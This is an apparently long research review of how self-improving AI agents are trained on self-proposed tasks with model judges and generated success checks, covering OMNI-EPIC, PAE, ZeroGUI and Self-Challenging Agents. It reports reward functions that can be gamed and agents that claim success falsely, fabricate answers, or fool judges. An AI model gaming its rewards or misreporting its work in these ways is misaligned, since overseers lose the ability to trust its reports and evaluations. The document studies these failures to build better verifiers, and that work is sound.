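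But the same model writes the reward function and the success check in one program, and they often share a fault. In Construction Site Cleanup, the reward function sets the flags that the check reads, and it gives ten points for each piece that touches its bin. In the cube task, the reward for "pushing the cube" increases when the robot walks toward the zone, with or without the cube, and the robot gets a bonus for every step it spends inside. In the wall task, the robot gets ten points each time it touches the wall, so it could back away and touch it again for ten more. Training would push an agent toward the behavior that these checks wrongly accept. The printed code doesn't show whether the trained agents took these shortcuts.

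Retries can also let a lenient check through. After a failure, a model revises the environment program, which contains both the check and the reward function. Suppose a failing agent has a 10% chance of passing each version of the check by mistake. If the errors in the original and revised versions are independent, the agent has a 1 − 0.9², or 19%, chance of passing at least one.

A revision can also loosen the rules of the task. One agent failed to cross 30 meters of ground scattered with rocks and trees. The paper describes the next version as having the same objective and fewer obstacles. In the code, the number of obstacles falls only from ten to nine, though they are now spaced further apart in a regular grid. Under the new description, hitting an obstacle also no longer ends the attempt. This is a reasonable way to make a task easier, but an agent could now pass even if it hits obstacles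 on the way across.

The check has its largest influence after training on a task ends, when it determines which tasks count as learned, which existing agents later ones inherit from, and which examples the proposer receives. The developers' argument covers how one agent learns one task, but not how the system chooses what to learn next.

### One false success, followed through the archive

If the agent in the wall task walks around the box and bumps into the wall, but `get_success` returns true, the archive will wrongly list a robot that can push a box into place, climb it and jump onto a wall two meters high.

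Some rounds later, the proposer receives this task as one of its five examples of learned tasks. Its prompt includes an instruction to propose something that suits the robot's current skills and a suggestion to add complexity to an existing task. It might reasonably propose that the robot climb onto the wall and then jump to a second one.

For the new task, the system starts with a copy of the agent from the learned task whose description and code are most similar. In this case, that is the agent that bumps into walls. It has two million steps to learn both the climb it had supposedly already learned and the new jump.

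If the new check is sound, the robot will probably fail, and the archive will record the double jump as too hard. The proposer uses failed tasks to judge what the robot can't do, so it may start to avoid climbing tasks, even though the robot was never properly trained to climb. If the new check also accepts contact with a wall as success, the archive will wrongly record the double jump as learned, adding a second false skill that builds on the first.

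The original mistake is also hard to correct. If the proposer suggests the wall task again, GPT-4o will compare it with the archive, find a nearly identical task and quite possibly discard the new one as a repeat. If it does, the agent misses the practice that would have taught it the task.

The paper doesn't trace a case like this, but its ablations (experiments that remove one part of the system) show how much the archive affects later tasks and training. Across five repetitions with 25 tasks each, agents that started from an earlier agent learned a median of 63.2% of their tasks, compared with 36.8% for agents that started from scratch. When the proposer received no failed examples, it kept proposing tasks like those the agents had already failed, and a run produced 7 learned tasks, compared with 16 in the main run. The system appears to benefit greatly from correct success labels, so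 incorrect ones could seriously harm its progress.

Several things limit that damage. Each task has its own agent, so a bad habit learned on one task doesn't spread to every skill, as it could with one shared agent. A copied agent can also unlearn a bad habit, and even a falsely rewarded behavior can be useful, as walking up to a wall is a first step toward climbing it. Most importantly, a sound check on the next task keeps the error from carrying into later ones. False successes would mainly waste training time if most checks were good, but they would accumulate if the checks repeated the same mistake.

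The published results can't distinguish these cases, because `get_success` supplied the counts of learned tasks in the ablations. The paper's main measure of progress, the number of new and interesting tasks the system creates and solves, also relies on `get_success`, so false successes raise it just as real ones do.

### Control and creativity

OMNI-EPIC's designers choose neither the tasks nor the tests. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) described the underlying problem four years before OMNI-EPIC, in the context of open-ended search, meaning any process that keeps producing new and varied results instead of converging on one goal. Clune later co-wrote OMNI-EPIC.

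Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three things that may not match. The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, including that nothing harmful happens. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm selects for. The agent incentives are the drives that the resulting agents acquire.

In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentives closely match the ideal objective. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentives are a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something valuable. Evolution, the standard example, selected for survival and reproduction, and human intelligence was one of many results. It also gave people drives such as hunger, which helped them survive when food was scarce and now contributes to obesity.

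Designers of open-ended systems influence the results only indirectly, so more freedom to discover tends to mean less control. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, so they make progress but may also publish instructions for making a weapon. In the other, a central agency decides who works on what, and discovery slows down. Ecoffet and colleagues also compare the designer of an open-ended system to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but does not design the products.

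They leave open whether such a regulator can succeed. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, which suggests that people can shape the products of an open-ended process afterward. But the cane toads released in Australia devastated ecosystems without solving the problem they were introduced for. In their view, a departure from the explicit incentives is not always a failure, since much of what people value, such as justice or art, goes beyond what evolution selected for.

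In OMNI-EPIC, the ideal objective is agents with a wide and growing range of skills. The explicit incentives are the prompts for interesting and learnable tasks, and the rule that a task counts as learned when `get_success` returns true. The agent incentives are whatever behaviors the agents learned from each reward function, which could include bumping into walls.

The designers still choose the robot, the simulator, the three tasks that start the archive and the wording of the prompts. The prompts give them only loose control over the tasks generated. The published task prompt says that the robot cannot grab, pick up, carry or stack objects, and it forbids tasks that require these actions. The long run nevertheless includes the construction site task, one in which the robot clears dishes from restaurant tables, and one in which it has to carry a ball across an outdoor field back to its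 starting point.

A success test could give the designers firmer control while limiting creativity less. It leaves the proposer free to suggest anything and restricts only what the system builds on afterward. A strict test would still reject some real successes, so the system would lose some useful starting points for new tasks.

OMNI-EPIC gives up much of this control by letting the model that proposes a task also write its success test. The designers require a test and decide what happens when an agent passes it, but the model decides what counts as passing. The designers could regain some control by reading the checks, by testing each check before any agent trains on it, as some later systems do, or by having a separate judge decide whether the agent succeeded. Reading the checks is practical for a run of 22 tasks but not for one that is supposed to continue indefinitely.

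*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that guidance which works early on may stop working as an open-ended system changes, so people have to keep updating it. OMNI-EPIC gets a new check for every task, which a fixed set of rules could not provide. But the model, rather than a person, writes each new check, and the designers find out that a check is wrong only if somebody inspects it.

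PyBullet still limits how wrong a check can be. The model can measure the wrong distance, as it did with the cube, but the cube's recorded position is reliable because the model did not write the physics engine. Faldor and colleagues eventually want the system to modify simulators or write its own, so that it could create any learning environment that a computer can run. The same model would then write the task, the success check and the simulator that the check measures.

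## Web and desktop agents: PAE and ZeroGUI

Unlike OMNI-EPIC's simulator, live websites don't expose their internal state, so web agents that practice on self-proposed tasks usually learn from model judges that look at screenshots. PAE (December 2024) did this for websites and ZeroGUI (May 2025) for desktop and phone software. Both teams also trained agents with several detectors, so their results show how a detector's errors affect the agent.

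### PAE: a verdict from three screenshots

PAE's agents are versions of LLaVa-1.6, an open VLM, with 7 or 34 billion parameters. At each step, the agent receives a screenshot in which every link, button and text box has a number. It writes out its reasoning, then chooses a number and an action such as clicking or typing. The attempt ends when the agent submits an answer or has taken ten steps.

In PAE's main experiments, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet both proposes the tasks and judges the attempts. The judge receives only the task, the last three screenshots and the agent's answer, and it returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. Zhou and colleagues chose this design to make judging as easy as possible, since the judge only has to decide whether the end result is right.

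The untrained 7B agent completed none of the tasks in WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses real websites such as Amazon and GitHub. If practice with PAE had started from this agent, the judge would have had almost no real successes to accept. The developers therefore first trained the agent to imitate Claude 3 Sonnet's attempts on other websites, which raised its success rate to 14.9%. Practice with PAE then raised it to 22.3%.

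### Outcome judges, step judges and generated checks

Zhou and colleagues compared three kinds of detector by training an agent with each. They tested the agents on WebArena Easy, which has 208 tasks on private copies of three websites and uses hand-written success tests. The agent trained with the outcome judge did best.

The step judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, rated whether each step brought the agent closer to its goal, and the agent imitated every step rated as correct. The ratings were too generous, and the agent ended up worse than it had been before practicing. A single step is often harder to judge than a final result. Opening a category page, for example, could be progress or a detour. The training method probably made the problem worse, because a generous step judge lets the agent imitate many steps from a failed attempt, while an outcome judge that rejects the attempt removes all of its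 steps from the training data.

For the generated checks, Claude received three examples of hand-written verification functions and wrote a new one for each task. A check might compare the final web address with the one the agent was supposed to reach. Claude often made up addresses that don't exist, so most tasks became impossible to pass and the agent had nothing to learn from. Most of the faulty OMNI-EPIC checks described earlier instead accepted failures. The model that wrote those checks had also written the environment, whereas Claude had to guess how somebody else's website worked.

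Later work has improved both of the losing designs. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that inspects the application before writing its checks, which deals with the cause of the made-up addresses. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, ordinary generated checks had a precision of 70.6%, slightly above the 68.2% of a VLM judge. Inspecting the application first raised precision to 80.3% and cut the share of failed attempts accepted as successes from 25.9% to 13.9%, but the verifier gave no verdict on 22% of attempts.

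Step judgments can also help when they supplement a judgment of the whole attempt. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to use Impress, a presentation program. The agent completed 33.6% of test tasks when its reward was a score for the whole attempt, and 38.8% when the reward also included the average step score. Yet on a separate benchmark, fewer than half of the steps the judge marked as errors were errors, and it found only a third of the real ones. Averaging the step scores limits the influence of any one misjudged step, and the score for the whole attempt still penalizes failure.

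### Why 8.6% and 1.7% are both right

To check PAE's judge, people with access to every screenshot and action reviewed 200 attempts by each of several agents. They disagreed with the judge on 8.6% of individual attempts. Zhou and colleagues found an average difference of only 1.7% between the overall success rates that people and the judge gave each agent.

The second figure is smaller because false positives and false negatives cancel out in an average. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 10 of an agent's 200 attempts and wrongly rejects 7. It has made 17 mistakes, or 8.5%, but its count of successes is off by only 3, or 1.5%.

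The smaller figure matters for ranking agents, but training depends on the individual verdicts, and even 8.6% makes the judge look better than it is. If the agent in this example actually succeeded in 30 of 200 attempts, close to the 7B agent's success rate before practice, the judge would accept 23 successes and 10 failures, so three in ten of the attempts the agent imitated would be failures.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, similarly found that when they ran the same judge twice on the same attempts, its overall accuracy was stable but 6% to 9% of its individual verdicts changed.

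### Is judging easier than doing?

PAE assumes that a model can judge tasks it cannot do. If the judge had to be able to do the tasks itself, a system like PAE could only pass on the skills of a stronger model.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by replacing Claude with Qwen2VL-7B, a small open VLM, as both proposer and judge. Qwen2VL-7B completed only 1.4% of WebVoyager tasks itself. Yet practicing on tasks it proposed and judged raised the LLaVa agent's success rate from 14.9% to 21.7%, almost as high as with Claude. The agent also improved from 9.1% to 13.7% on 85 websites where it had never practiced.

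Claude 3 Sonnet graded the WebVoyager attempts, so the agent trained with Claude's verdicts was also tested by Claude. The agent trained with Qwen's verdicts had no such advantage, though the two judges may share some errors. The results on WebArena Easy are more reliable because they come from hand-written tests:

| Proposer and judge | Its own success as an agent | LLaVa-7B after practice (18.0% before) |
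|---|---|---|
| Qwen2VL-7B | 7.5% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2VL-72B | 23.9% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.0% | 24.6% |

The best of the three agents was trained with the middle judge, and two of the agents outperformed their judges. This is strong evidence that a model can be a useful judge without being a good agent.

The Qwen models failed at WebVoyager mostly because they lacked basic navigation skills that a judge doesn't need, such as knowing which button to click. The argument is weaker for a model that fails because it misreads the screen or misunderstands the request, since it will probably make the same mistake when judging.

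Some tasks are also about as hard to check as to do. For example, a judge can't confirm that a product was the cheapest without evidence about the other products.

LLaVa did the tasks and Qwen judged them, so the experiment also doesn't show that a model can improve by judging itself. PAE's method later gave weak results when an 8B model judged its own attempts. Some developers nevertheless use one model in both roles. *CUARewardBench* (2025) notes that UI-TARS-2, a computer-use agent, judges its own attempts at general web tasks during reinforcement learning.

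### ZeroGUI: fewer false positives, better agent

*ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to propose tasks from a screenshot of the computer's starting state and example tasks. The main agent, UI-TARS-7B, made 64 attempts at each task and learned from comparing them. Training skipped tasks on which the judge accepted all or none of the attempts.

The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, was prompted to describe what success would look like, go through the screenshots one by one, and decide whether the task was complete in the last one. If the agent completed the task and then undid it, the attempt counted as a failure.

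To compare judge designs, the developers labeled a set of UI-TARS attempts by hand and measured each design's precision and recall. They then trained a separate agent with each design and tested it on OSWorld tasks in a web browser, an email program and a media player. Hand-written tests determined the final scores.

| Judge design | Precision | Recall | Agent's later test success |
|---|---|---|---|
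| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots plus the agent's own account | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| All screenshots, no account, four unanimous votes | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

A judge that received only the final screenshot had a precision of 47.5% and a recall of 40.4%. It could not compare the screen before and after an action, which is necessary for judging some tasks.

The percentages in the table fit a sample with 47 real successes. If so, adding the agent's account led the judge to accept 6 more real successes but 19 more failures. Requiring four positive verdicts removed 5 real successes and 10 failures from the accepted set.

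The agents' test results ranked in the same order as the detectors' precision, not their recall. This may be partly due to chance, since the differences are only 1.6 points each and repeated tests in the main experiments varied by about a point. But there are also good reasons to expect this order.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to positive rewards giving the agent more information than negative ones. The agent learns a specific thing to do from an accepted attempt, but a rejected attempt rules out only one of many ways to fail. A false positive therefore reinforces a specific wrong behavior. A false negative often does little harm because the judge may accept another successful attempt at the same task.

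The training formula also softens the effect of false negatives. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so accepted attempts get more weight when they are rare. Suppose 8 of 64 attempts really succeed:

| What the judge accepts | Weight on each accepted attempt | Total weight on accepted successes | Total weight on accepted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
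| All 8 successes | 2.6 | 21 | 0 |
| Only 4 of the successes | 3.9 | 15 | 0 |
| All 8 successes and 8 failures | 1.7 | 14 | 14 |

Missing half of the successes reduces the total weight on accepted successes by about a quarter. Accepting eight failures reduces that weight by a third and also pushes the agent as hard toward the failures as toward the successes.

### Why training worked with so many false successes

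Even with the strictest judge, almost four in ten rewarded attempts in the labeled sample were failures. Training still raised UI-TARS's success rate on the whole OSWorld benchmark from 17.7% to 20.2%. The 20.2% figure includes a second stage in which the agent practiced on the test tasks, with only the judge providing rewards.

Training worked because the accepted attempts were still much more likely to be successful than the agent's average attempt. A judge whose precision exceeds the agent's true success rate accepts a larger share of successes than of failures, so its rewards favor success on average. A precision of 61.5% is far above the agent's 17.7% success rate on OSWorld, though the generated tasks may have been somewhat easier than OSWorld's.

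Failed attempts that the detector accepts can also contain useful steps, such as opening the right menu. If these attempts fail in different ways, they don't all push the agent toward the same mistake.

The rejected attempts also helped. Yang and colleagues trained one agent only to imitate accepted attempts, collecting new ones as it improved, and it reached 24.5% on the smaller test set. An agent trained with reinforcement learning, which also used the rejected attempts, reached 27.2%.

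### Forgetting that some tasks are impossible

Of OSWorld's 369 tasks, 30 are impossible, for example because they call for a feature that the software doesn't have. An agent passes these only by declaring them impossible. ZeroGUI's training improved UI-TARS's success on the possible tasks from 11.3% to 15.8%, a larger gain than on the full benchmark. Together, the scores on the possible tasks and the full benchmark imply that the share of impossible tasks UI-TARS recognized fell from roughly 90% to 70%.

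Yang and colleagues suggest that the judge lacked the knowledge of the software needed to recognize impossible tasks, and that false positives made the agent overconfident. Screenshots also give a judge little basis for rewarding a correct refusal, because they may look the same when an agent has given up.

The developers had tried to prevent this by telling GPT-4o to include some impossible tasks, for which the right response was known in advance. In the smaller test, an agent trained with these examples recognized 41.3% of impossible tasks, compared with 22.1% for an agent trained without them. However, the examples didn't fully prevent the decline on the full benchmark.

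PAE's proposer generated impossible tasks by accident. Given only the name OpenStreetMap, it generated a task that required a movie theater's current showtimes, which the site doesn't have. Giving the proposer screenshots from people's use of the site raised the trained agent's success rate on map tasks from 19.5% to 21.7%.

### The agent's answer and the agent's claims

PAE gives its judge the agent's final answer, while ZeroGUI got better results by withholding everything the agent wrote. The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Many WebVoyager tasks are questions, such as which settings a programming tool's documentation describes, so the judge needs to see the agent's answer. ZeroGUI's tasks mostly ask for a change to the computer, such as saving some emails in a certain folder, and the agent may write that it has saved them when it hasn't.

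An answer also needs support from the screenshots. PAE's agents sometimes made up information, such as claiming to have found a product while still on Google's home page. Practice with PAE reduced the 7B agent's rate of this error from 37% to 23%, which suggests that the judge often rejected made-up information. The people who labeled attempts for OSReward applied a stricter rule. They counted an attempt as a failure if the agent had not obtained or verified its answer through the computer, even when the answer was correct.

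AgentRewardBench includes examples of agents' false claims misleading a judge. In one, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its reasoning and accepted the attempt as successful. In another, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened one from the first row but described it as the right one, and a judge without screenshots accepted that description.

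In OSReward, by contrast, Sun and colleagues found that removing the agent's reasoning and the record of its actions lowered the judges' accuracy by an average of 7.2 percentage points. These judges received only the last five screenshots, so the text was their only evidence of what had happened earlier. ZeroGUI's judge received every screenshot, so it had less need for the text.

Most of the useful text was the record of the agent's actions, since removing the reasoning but keeping the actions lowered the score by 1.8 points. The record is evidence of what the agent did, such as typing a certain name into a form, while its reasoning may include opinions about the result, such as that the form is now correct.

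In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B judge to work from only the instruction and a video of the screen. Its accuracy was 84.7%.

It is probably best to give the judge the agent's actions and any answer or refusal the task requires, but not the agent's reasoning or claims of success. This may slightly reduce overall accuracy, but ZeroGUI's results suggest that the reduction is acceptable if it removes enough false positives.

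### Strict rules and lenient judges

AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 attempts by four models at tasks from five web benchmarks, each labeled by experts. Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges on it. The most precise, built on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. A smaller judge was less precise when given both a screenshot and a text description of the page than when given the screenshot alone.

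The benchmarks' official rules had the opposite weakness and rejected many real successes. In one task, an agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. It answered with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park, but the rule rejected this answer because only the park's name was accepted.

These errors were large enough to change the ranking of agents on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks:

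| Agent | Success according to experts | According to the GPT-4o judge | According to the official rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |

Both automatic methods ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts ranked GPT-4o well ahead. PAE's individual errors mostly canceled out in its averages, but that can't be relied on, since here the judge overestimated GPT-4o by about 8 points and Qwen2.5-VL by 19.

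The judges also missed details of the request. In one task, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put that cereal in the cart but never bought it, and the judge described the purchase as complete.

### When another window hides the evidence

Several programs can be open at once on a desktop and cover one another, which is less of a problem on websites. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 181 office tasks, most of which involve more than one program. A typical task might be to calculate a figure in a spreadsheet, add it to a document and email the result.

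The judge, Qwen3-VL-Plus, gives a verdict on the whole task and on intermediate checkpoints, such as whether the agent opened the right file. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of two people on 100 tasks containing 518 checkpoints. Agreement was strong, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 on checkpoints and 0.83 on final results, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The remaining errors came mainly from limits on what was visible to the judge. It gave false positives when an action seemed to have worked but a change of window hid the program's real state. In one of the benchmark's examples, an agent tried to copy data from a spreadsheet into a document, but the switch between programs failed and it pasted the data back into the spreadsheet. A judge that relied on the list of actions could easily mistake this for a successful transfer.

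False negatives occurred when the agent reached the right state and then minimized the window or switched to another program. Reading the screenshots more carefully would not solve either problem if the evidence isn't in them. The judge would need to open the saved document or use a check that reads the file.

### How accurate computer-use judges are in 2026

Judges have improved considerably since PAE. Sun and colleagues tested 27 of them on 1,019 human-labeled attempts at web, phone and desktop tasks. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, was 89.7% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 69.7% on 284 hard cases, most of which the human labelers had disagreed on at first. Many of the hard cases were failed attempts that looked finished.

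The judges still mostly err by being too lenient. Across all 27 judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and accepting an unfinished task was the most common error for every judge. A majority vote among the top three was only about a point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the judges tended to make mistakes on the same attempts. ZeroGUI used a unanimous vote for a different purpose, to remove more of the failures, even though it also rejected some real successes.

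Cost also affects which judge developers use. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest training run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. They trained a 9B judge that could do the same work for about $68. It was 86.1% accurate on the full set and 60.2% on the hard cases.

Longer tasks make judging harder because the decisive evidence may be in one screenshot out of hundreds. Wan and colleagues always showed the judge the decisive screenshot, but its performance fell as they added more screenshots from the same attempt. Adding the same amount of meaningless image data didn't have this effect, so the cause was probably distracting content rather than length. ZeroGUI shows its judge every screenshot, which may therefore work better for its short tasks than for long ones.

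*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on recordings of people doing desktop tasks. The recordings had a median length of 121 steps. Each person recorded two similar tasks, and the researchers swapped the instructions to create failures. In one example, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, and the rest of the work looks competent and finished.

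On the harder part of this benchmark, the best judge was GPT-5.5 with tools that let it search the recording and choose which screenshots to open. Its balanced accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 68.6% without tools. But tools reduced the score of Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, from 77.6% to 70.4%.

The best scores of these two models were only about three points apart, but they made very different errors:

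| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision if 10% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with tools | 71.8% | 10.0% | 44% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B without tools | 93.8% | 38.5% | 21% |

The first two columns are measured, and the last is calculated from them. For training on new, difficult tasks, GPT-5.5 would be the better choice even though it rejects many more real successes. The exact rates may not carry over to agents, because a person doing a slightly different task fails differently from an agent that gets lost, and because these recordings contain no false claims from an agent.

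*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that its verifier accepted almost no failed attempts as successes, while the standard WebVoyager judge accepted at least 45% of them. Giving the older judges the same underlying model as the new verifier helped only a little, so most of the improvement came from the design.

PAE's judge works similarly to the WebVoyager judge, but its 8.6% disagreement with people implies that it accepted far fewer than 45% of failures. The two judges scored different attempts, and a judge's error rate depends on how convincing the failures are, so developers can't assume that a rate measured on one agent will hold for another.

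The best evidence that a judge can replace hand-written rules in training comes from SeekJudge. Wan and colleagues trained two agents on three groups of OSWorld tasks, using either the official rules or their 9B judge for the reward. They used the official rules to grade the final tests in both cases. On average, the agents trained with the judge completed 3.3 percentage points more of the test tasks, with a standard error of 1.15 points. Part of the advantage may come from the judge's more detailed scores, but in a test on Impress tasks, rewards based only on its yes-or-no verdicts still did better than the rules, by 35.9% to 30.4%. The experiment used tasks written by people, so it didn't test the judge on the impossible and ambiguous tasks that a proposer can produce.

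## Self-Challenging Agents: filtering out bad checks before training

PAE's generated checks failed because the model that wrote them had to guess web addresses, and OMNI-EPIC's developers used checks without first running them on a correct and an incorrect attempt. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, June 2025), which has the same first author as PAE, addresses both problems. The proposer explores the environment before it writes a task, and a program tests each check before any agent trains on it.

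The proposer writes every task in a format called Code-as-Task, which has four parts: an instruction that states the task in words, a verification function that serves as the generated check, an example solution in code that should pass the check, and at least three failure cases, which are near misses that should fail it.

A program then resets the environment and runs everything. It keeps the task only if all the code works, the example solution passes and every failure case fails. Otherwise it sends the error message back to the proposer, which can revise the task.

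### Returning a skateboard

One of the environments is the retail part of Tau-Bench, a customer service benchmark. The agent has about 15 tools for reading and changing a shop's database, and a language model plays the customer. The tools' documentation doesn't list customers or orders, so a proposer that read only the documentation would have to invent them. The Self-Challenging proposer instead looks up a customer's details, then the customer's orders and the products in them.

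In one of the resulting tasks, Olivia Nguyen wants to return a skateboard from order #W112 and be refunded through PayPal. The verification function looks up the order and checks whether the first item on its list of returns has the skateboard's ID and whether the refund goes to her PayPal account. The example solution for such a task is a direct call to the return tool with the right values. A failure case makes the same call with the wrong item or the wrong payment method.

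The agent receives none of this code. It has to find the customer's account and order, then make the return during a conversation. This is harder than writing the example solution, because the proposer already has the right IDs when it writes the call.

Zhou and colleagues present this as a high-quality task, but the printed check reads only the first item on the list. An agent that returned the skateboard and something else could pass if the skateboard came first. Only a failure case that returned an extra item would reveal this flaw.

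### What each filter removed

To find out what each part of the format contributed, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model from Meta, propose retail tasks using four designs. The same model attempted the tasks that remained after filtering, and one of the researchers labeled 50 attempts for each design.

| What the proposer had to supply | Tasks that survived | What the labels showed |
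|---|---|---|
| An instruction only, as in PAE | No filter | Many impossible or ambiguous tasks |
| A check that runs | 47.7% | Only slightly better |
| A solution that passes the check | 9.5% | Far fewer impossible tasks, but more false positives |
| Failure cases that the check rejects | 5.2% | No false positives, but many tasks with incomplete instructions |

"Self-Challenging Agents" uses "false negative" more broadly than usual, to mean any reward of zero that was not the agent's fault, including zeros on impossible tasks.

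A typical PAE-style instruction was to return "some items" from any delivered orders, exchange the rest and cancel whatever was still pending. No check could determine which items were the right ones. Requiring a verification function helped little, because the function often referred to an order that didn't exist.

Requiring a passing solution removed most of these tasks, since no solution can return an item from a nonexistent order. But it also raised the number of failed attempts that the checks accepted. Adding the failure cases brought that number to zero in a sample of 50 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

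### Why a passing solution favors lenient checks

A small model often writes a faulty solution. A sound check rejects it and the program discards the task, while a check that accepts almost anything passes it and the program keeps the task. The filter therefore discards many sound checks and keeps nearly all the lenient ones.

In one task that survived the filtering, the customer wanted to exchange a steel water bottle for a glass one, but the check tested only whether the order's status was "pending (item modified)". An exchange for the wrong product would also pass.

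Zhou and colleagues found that some checks passed even when the agent did nothing. This can happen when a check tests for a condition that was already true at the start. For instance, if the water bottle order had been modified earlier, an agent could pass without touching it.

This example uses invented numbers to show how strong the effect can be. Suppose a proposer writes 1,000 tasks whose code runs. Of these, 600 are impossible and have checks that reject everything, 300 have sound checks, and 100 have checks that accept everything. The proposer writes a correct solution for a third of the tasks with sound checks. An agent then makes one attempt at each surviving task and truly succeeds on 20% of those that are possible.

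| Filter | Impossible tasks | Sound checks | Lenient checks | Precision of accepted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code runs | 600 | 300 | 100 | 50% |
| The solution must also pass | 0 | 100 | 100 | 33% |
| The failure cases must also fail | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

In the first row, the agent gets 60 accepted attempts from the sound checks, all real successes, and 100 from the lenient checks, of which 20 are real. After the second filter, the sound checks supply only 20 of the 120 accepted attempts, so two-thirds of the attempts the agent learns from are failures, and the training data is worse than it was with no solutions at all.

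Precision falls because the filter removes 200 sound tasks. The 600 impossible tasks don't affect precision, because none of their attempts were ever accepted. If p is the chance that the proposer writes a correct solution to a sound task, the filter multiplies the ratio of lenient to sound checks by 1/p. Here p is a third, so the ratio goes from 1:3 to 1:1. If the proposer solved 90% of the sound tasks, the ratio would barely change.

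The number of invented tasks remaining falls from 1,000 to 200 to 100. The published percentages, scaled to start at 1,000, give 1,000, 199 and 109. Other mixtures of tasks would fit as well, but the match shows that the effect doesn't need extreme assumptions. Lenient checks could have been only a tenth of the working code and still made up half of what passed the second filter.

The choice of proposer also affects which tasks remain after filtering. Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by the length of the example solution. Filtering narrowed the range of difficulty among the 8B model's tasks but left it largely unchanged among a 70B model's tasks, presumably because the larger model could solve more of its own harder tasks.

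### Testing a check with no attempt at all

The easiest failure case to produce is the starting state, before anybody has acted. If the check passes in that state, the task can be discarded. This would catch checks that accept everything and checks whose condition is true from the start.

It would also discard some legitimate tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that an agent that took no action passed 40% of the human-written tasks in Tau-Bench's airline environment. They removed these tasks from their experiments to reduce noise. Some may have been valid, because an agent that correctly refuses a request also leaves the database unchanged. To check a refusal, a program would need to examine what the agent told the customer as well as the final state of the database.

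### What the failure cases miss

Failure cases easily expose a check that accepts everything, but a check that omits one condition is harder to catch. If the check ignores the payment method, only a failure case that uses the wrong payment method and gets everything else right can reveal the fault. If the case also has the wrong item, the check will reject it because of the item, and the fault will go unnoticed. The proposer writes both the check and the failure cases, so it may leave the same condition out of both.

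The filters also don't test whether the instruction is complete. One instruction asked for help returning one of the customer's latest orders without specifying which. Another asked for the return of a smart thermostat but included nothing to identify the customer's account. The proposer had already looked up the order when it wrote the solution and the check, so the solution passed the check and the failure cases failed it. The agent started with only the instruction, so it had no way to succeed. The developers also removed order numbers from retail instructions so that the agent would have to look them up, which may have made some instructions vaguer.

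These tasks waste attempts but do less harm than lenient checks, because they add no failures to the training data.

More recent pipelines test the instruction by having another model try the task. *ProgAgent* (2026), which trains agents to coordinate tools by writing programs, gives each task to an independent agent that writes its own solution and looks for mismatches between the instruction, the environment and the check. The developers repair the faulty tasks, and then DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open language model, attempts each task eight times at each of four sizes. The developers keep a task only if the check accepts one to six of the eight attempts at every size, which reduced 250 candidates to 215.

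The lower limit removes tasks that look impossible, including those with missing information. The upper limit is meant to remove easy tasks, but it also removes checks that accept everything. A check that accepts half of all failures could still pass both limits.

*SearchArt* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions by searching, sends tasks that no attempt solves to a stronger verification stage and treats a single success as evidence that a task is feasible. A single success is fairly good evidence for search questions, because an agent is unlikely to match a specific reference answer by accident. It would be much weaker evidence if the check were lenient.

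### Training on the tasks that survived

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B proposed 800 tasks, made 12,000 attempts and learned to imitate those that its checks accepted. The developers then tested it on existing benchmark tasks, which came with their own success tests. For comparison, they trained the same model with PAE's design, in which Llama-3.1-8B wrote only instructions and was prompted to judge its own attempts.

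| Test environment | Before training | PAE's design | Self-Challenging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation tools | 20.3% | 27.6% | 31.8% |
| Web browsing | 16.2% | 14.0% | 44.9% |
| Retail | 8.9% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Airline | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Average | 12.0% | 12.9% | 23.5% |

The average nearly doubled, but web browsing accounts for more than 60% of the total gain. In the other three environments, the average gain was just under 6 percentage points. Most of what the agent learned was specific to each environment, such as asking customers for their email address before checking an account. Training one model on all four sets of tasks gave no further benefit.

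Self-Challenging Agents differs from PAE in its tasks as well as its judge. PAE's proposer worked from the tool documentation and the first screen, so its tasks were vaguer, and no filter removed the impossible ones. The 10.6-point difference could therefore come from better tasks, better verdicts, or both.

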